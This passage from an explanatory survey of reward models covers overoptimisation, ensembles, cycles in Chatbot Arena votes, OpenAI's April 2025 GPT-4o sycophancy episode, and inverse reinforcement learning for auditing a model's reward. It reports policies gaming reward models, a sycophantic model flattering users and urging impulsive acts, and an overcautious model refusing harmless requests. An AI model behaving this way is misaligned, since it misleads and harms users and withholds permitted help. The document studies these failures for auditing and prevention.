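If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward starts at −0.98 and only the best response becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can avoid an arbitrarily long delay if the best response is rare enough at the start, and their simulations show this effect. The proof assumes that raising the probability of one response doesn't directly raise that of similar ones. If the mediocre and best responses are alike, learning one can help with learning the other.

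A developer can't safely plant such errors without knowing which responses are mediocre. A policy that avoids the mediocre response also misses out on its reward of 0.8 until it learns the best response.

The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two rules at once, where one rule might be to start with a verb. When one rule was much easier at first, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach both. There were exceptions where partial credit taught both rules and the stricter reward failed.

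They also built a *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

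### Testing the benchmarks

Malik and colleagues ran this kind of test on RewardBench 2, using PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level. That level was close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts.

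Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* around individual users' needs. Each of its 2,830 pairs has one response that meets a particular user's criteria and one designed to ignore them, and people checked that both were otherwise good. The researchers then used six scalar reward models to guide a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty. A larger language model scored the policy's answers against each user's criteria. The averages over three subject areas are below.

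| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score, best of 16 | Score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The least accurate reward model trained the second-best policy. PPO training with two of the six reward models left the policy worse than it started, although best-of-16 selection with each of the six had improved its outputs.

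The rank correlation between accuracy and the final score, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised benchmarks reached at most 0.14. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results don't establish Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers point out that a thousand or so questions per subject measure each model's accuracy precisely, but this doesn't make up for having only six models to rank.

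Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained reward models for search agents, which look up documents before answering. The reward models grade from 1 to 7 how well an answer uses its sources. For instance, an answer gets a low grade if its two citations trace back to the same press release. Two of these models, each with 4 billion parameters, assigned the correct grade to 83.9% and 73.5% of benchmark examples.

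The researchers trained the same starting policy with each reward model, keeping the retrieved documents fixed, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the answers to 512 questions. The share of answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2% with the more accurate reward model and to about 30% with the other. The experiment covered only one pair of reward models and one starting policy. The reward models also learned from set grades instead of human comparisons, and the experiment measured how well the answers used evidence, not whether they were right.

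Cleaning up the training labels can also lead to a better policy. *CleanRM* (2026) trains reward models on noisy safety comparisons, with and without methods for correcting the noise. With the same starting policy and algorithm, one correction method raised the trained policy's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.665 to 0.727. But a better reward model doesn't always clearly improve the policy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy trained with a judge that had better calibration and rankings scored 1.3 points higher on a mathematics test than a policy trained with another judge, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

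### Why accuracy sometimes predicts and sometimes doesn't

These results are compatible with the theory, which is only that accuracy isn't enough by itself. Zhao's two reward models started from the same language model, used the same seven grades and differed by ten points in accuracy. They probably differed less in other ways than Ma's six did, which came from two developers and ranged from 1 to 20 billion parameters. Malik's plateau also fits the theory, since other properties can outweigh a moderate difference in accuracy.

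The source of the benchmark's responses also matters. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the pairs in *Personalized RewardBench*, and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters writes very different answers. This difference could explain why accuracy predicted so little even for best-of-16 selection, which depends only on the ranking. The guarantee for best-of-n selection requires correct rankings of the candidates that the policy produces.

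The method and length of training can change which reward model performs best. When Fang and colleagues compared reward models on one policy, three performed similarly in best-of-n selection, but two quickly made the policy worse under PPO. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two judges that write out their reasoning, only one of which was specially trained for judging. The policy that learned from the trained judge was ahead when it peaked at a gold rating of 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, behind the other judge's policy at 542.

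For generative reward models, checking the reasoning as well as the verdict may better predict the quality of the policies they train. *R-Align* (2026) reports that accuracy on one set of human preferences correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also required sound reasoning correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little room to distinguish the models.

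Before training starts, a developer can check how the reward model ranks the policy's own responses and how widely its scores vary. The developer would still need a short training run, with independent evaluation along the way, to see when quality begins to fall.

### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

Collecting new comparisons during training, which helped in the *Pong* experiment, should also reduce overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If training covers the same total distance in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should rise by an extra

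$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a distance of 2.72, one stage gains 1.36 and two stages gain 2.30. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The improvement can't continue indefinitely, because the formula would give unlimited gains as the number of stages grew.

The benefit of updating a reward model during training can be short-lived. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training in which an expert model supplied new scores at each stage. Each update realigned the scalar reward model with the expert, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 steps. A reward model that learned from the expert's written feedback as well as its scores resisted overoptimisation significantly better.

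Another remedy is an ensemble of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes combining their scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. If three models score one response 9, 2 and 1 and another 3, 3 and 3, the first response ranks higher by average score, but the second ranks higher by lowest score.

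| Rule | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | 2.7 | 3 |

The average favours the first response because of a single high score, which may be a mistake. The other two rules favour the response to which the models give similar scores.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with a single reward model, and found that an ensemble of three reduced the fall. One network with three output layers did about as well as three full networks, with much less computation. But even using the ensemble's lowest score as the reward protects the policy only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. Models trained on the same comparisons can all overrate a response, for instance if the judges never noticed a wrong dose.

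## What systems in use reveal

Outsiders can't swap the reward model behind a chatbot already in use, but they can study people's votes, the developer's account of what happened and the text the chatbot writes. This evidence can expose problems that experiments missed, though it rarely shows what caused them.

### Circular votes in Chatbot Arena

If one score per chatbot explained how people vote, the log odds of each chatbot beating the next would add up to zero around any loop of chatbots. Xing tested this on 57,477 contests between 64 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped the ties (31% of contests), kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and used the largest group of chatbots that these pairs linked. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots.

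Xing then found the scores whose differences came closest to the observed log odds, and measured how much they failed to explain:

$$\text{cyclic share} = \frac{\sum w\,(\text{observed log odds} - \text{fitted log odds})^2}{\sum w\,(\text{observed log odds})^2}$$

Here *w* is the share of votes that each pair received. In the earlier example with log odds of 1, 1 and 5, every fitted value is off by 5/3, so the cyclic share is 3 × (5/3)² / 27, or 31%. In the Arena votes it was 4.2%.

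Chance alone would produce some cycles. The average pair had about 200 votes, so even if people were evenly split, the observed win rate would typically be off by 3.5 percentage points. To account for this, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and only about 0.8% of them reached the real figure (p = 0.008). A single set of scores is therefore unlikely to explain all the pooled votes. The result held with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair, but it weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side.

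The scores still predict votes almost as well as possible. Compared with fitting each pair separately, they lose only 0.0034 bits per vote. Much of this loss is noise too. Xing's test statistic for the misfit was 70.6, and noise alone would give about 43, the number of independent loops in the data. The rest amounts to

$$\frac{70.6 - 43}{2 \times 15{,}001 \times \ln 2} \approx 0.0013 \text{ bits per vote}$$

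That is roughly the penalty for predicting an even split when people divide 52 to 48. Differences in the chatbots' general quality explain most of the voting. Each pair's votes also cover many people and prompts, so some of the departures probably cancel out.

Limited attention could produce these cycles, but so could pooling votes on different topics. Suppose chatbots A, B and C have true scores of 3, 1 and 0 for coding, and 0, 1 and 0 for writing. Users vote exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and half the prompts are about coding and half about writing.

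| Choice | Coding | Writing | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 27% | 57% |
| B over C | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A over C | 95% | 50% | 73% |

Scores that fit the first two pooled figures imply that A beats C 79% of the time, but the true figure is 73%. The pooled votes fail the test even though nobody overlooked anything and each topic has scores that fit perfectly.

When Xing split the votes by topic, the cyclic share was highest for coding, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise. It was 4.1% against 2.9% for creative prompts, and mathematics showed no excess. With so few votes per topic, even the coding result could be chance (p = 0.088). Xing considers the order of the topics suggestive because code is hard to evaluate, though long calculations in mathematics are hard to check too.

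The test also applies to scores for whole chatbots, whereas a reward model scores each response to a prompt. In the coding and writing example, a scalar reward model could predict every vote correctly by giving A's code high scores and its prose low scores. Testing for cycles among individual responses would require repeated votes on the same responses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The cycle test couldn't detect a steady bias towards agreeable answers, because the bias would cancel around every loop. Such a bias may have contributed to a well-known failure in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

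OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing behind the update. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

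Before the release, the company's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy. It released the new version because of the positive user trial, and later called that decision wrong.

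The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI says its measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in the trial. The expert testers' impressions were more useful because they didn't depend on the ratings used in training.

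The company could observe these events directly, but its explanation of them is more tentative. Its early assessment is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

This could happen if, to use invented numbers, the main reward gave a candid reply 3 and a flattering one 2, and each of two new signals added 0.6 to the flattering reply. Either signal alone would raise the flattering reply to 2.6, still below the candid one, but both together would raise it to 3.2, and training would favour it. To test the explanation, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without each change in turn and measure its sycophancy. Its published accounts don't report such an experiment or give the weights of the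 signals. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there is no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant and regret acting on it a year later, but the thumbs-up records only the first reaction. If this explanation is right, giving user ratings less weight would help, but the ratings would still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI therefore planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

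The episode is only indirect evidence that preference data reward agreement. OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but gives no figures, and users in the trial may have liked the update for its other improvements. Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons developers usually collect. The rater often asked the question and may have a stake in the answer, whereas a hired annotator usually compares responses to someone else's prompt. A more direct test would show both users and annotators pairs of equally polite and detailed responses, where one agrees with the user's mistaken belief and the other corrects it. If users chose agreement more often than annotators did, that would suggest the source of the feedback matters.

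After the withdrawal, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early. These changes could help catch sycophancy whatever its cause.

### Inferring a finished model's reward

Another approach is to infer a reward that would explain the finished model's behaviour, without using the training signals. This is inverse reinforcement learning, with the language model in place of the human demonstrator. The *maximum-entropy* version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses the most even probabilities that match the observed behaviour.

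Suppose a model can write four replies to a professor's email, two with an apology and two without, and it apologises 80% of the time. An auditor who knows only this has no reason to favour either apologetic reply, so the method gives each of them 40% and each of the others 10%. The same probabilities result if an apology adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to a reply's reward and each reply's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its reward. Rawat and Rust point out that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them but that the observer can't see everything they take into account.

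A language model doesn't start from even probabilities, so an auditor uses the formula behind DPO to compare the trained model with the model it started from. In the earlier example with a polite and a curt reply, the change in their probabilities implies a reward gap of about 2β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. That gives the correct gap of 1 if β is 0.5, but 2 if β is 1, so an auditor who doesn't know β can't tell which is right. The formula also assumes that training reached the best possible policy. If training stopped early, the auditor recovers a reward under which the unfinished policy would be the best possible.

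Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply this idea using only samples of text, without access to either model's probabilities. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train a separate network, *R*, to pick out the trained model's response:

$$P(\text{correct pick}) = \frac{e^{R(y_+)}}{e^{R(y_+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{R(y_j)}}$$

Here *y*₊ is the trained model's response and the *y*ⱼ are the others. If there were only one response from the starting model, this would be the Bradley–Terry formula with the trained model's response as the winner. The network therefore learns how typical a response is of the trained model, and the auditor interprets that as reward.

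### How well the recovered rewards match

Researchers need to know the real reward to check a recovered one, so these studies train their own models on a known reward and then try to infer it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then inferred the reward with an older *maximum-margin* method, which looks for a reward that separates good outputs from bad ones by as much as possible. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% and 89% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic.

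Those figures were slightly higher than the original classifier's own accuracy. A perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the original, so accuracy at spotting toxicity is a doubtful measure of how well the reward was recovered. The researchers also trained new models on the recovered rewards. The larger model's rate of toxic outputs fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the recovered reward, and to 22.2% with the original. This close match is weak evidence of recovery, because the original training had barely changed the model.

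Later studies used larger models. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and fitted a weighted sum of the language model's internal features.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Known reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 million and 410 million | Toxicity classifier | Classified 84% and 89% of sentences correctly |
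| Bou and colleagues | 1 billion and 8 billion | Toxicity classifier | Scored the trained model's text higher in 75% and 77% of pairs |
| Bou and colleagues | 1 billion and 8 billion | Helpfulness reward model | The same, in about 73% of pairs for both |
| Beigi and colleagues | 7 billion | Five reward models | Agreed with the known reward on 84–88% of pairs |

The percentages measure different things. The starting model often writes harmless text too, so even the true toxicity reward wouldn't always score the trained model's text higher than the starting model's. Only the last row directly measures agreement with the known reward.

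Beigi and colleagues also trained new policies on their recovered rewards. GPT-4 chose the new policies' responses over those of the original trained model 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean it chose each equally often. A policy trained with DPO on the same text did slightly better. The recovered rewards were therefore good enough to reproduce most of the behaviour, but different rewards might have done so too.

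### Several rewards for one model

The ambiguity appeared in the first of these studies, in which Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the saved models classified text about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic text while others gave large rewards for harmless text. The model had learned from a single classifier, so these differences came from the fitting and contain no information about disagreement between people. The researchers nevertheless regard the variety as useful because it could reflect differences in human preferences.

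A recovered reward that separates good and bad text better can be further from the true reward. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward got wrong or scored almost equally. The table shows results for a model with 410 million parameters. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen preferred text outscores a randomly chosen rejected one. Distance is calculated after removing differences in scale and any added constant, and runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (exact opposites). Two unrelated sets of scores that follow bell curves would be about 1.4 apart.

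| Maximum-entropy method | Separation | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 0.885 | 0.71 |
| Extra weight on errors found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.63 |
| Extra weight on pairs with small or reversed gaps | 0.922 | 0.82 |

The last version separates the texts best but is furthest from the true reward, perhaps because it pushes apart texts that should have similar scores. The version closest to the true reward relied on toxicity labels, which an auditor wouldn't have without already knowing that the reward was about toxicity.

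Bou and colleagues keep a range of plausible rewards instead of choosing one. They start with a broad bell curve for each feature's weight and update it over five rounds of data. Five rounds narrowed the range far more than one round did, but accuracy on pairs was about the same (75% compared with 76%). A narrow range means that few rewards of the assumed form fit the data, but the assumed form could still be wrong.

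The narrowing did matter when the researchers trained new policies. A policy trained on the first round's average reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on the later rounds' rewards wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as policies trained on the true reward. The width of the range can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, it distinguished the affected outputs from the others far better than a toxicity classifier did.

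An auditor also needs to know what a recovered reward favours. Beigi and colleagues split the reward they recovered into contributions from thousands of learned features, then looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to known examples of bad behaviour. In a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, for habits like restating a point or adding needless caveats. In an overcautious model, penalising the features they found cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly.

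This method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone has to notice the problem first. With GPT-4o, an auditor could have collected flattering replies once users had seen them, then compared the model's outputs before and after the update. The recovered reward might have shown that the new version favoured agreement more strongly. But it would have combined the effects of every change in the update, so it couldn't have shown whether the thumbs-up data were responsible.
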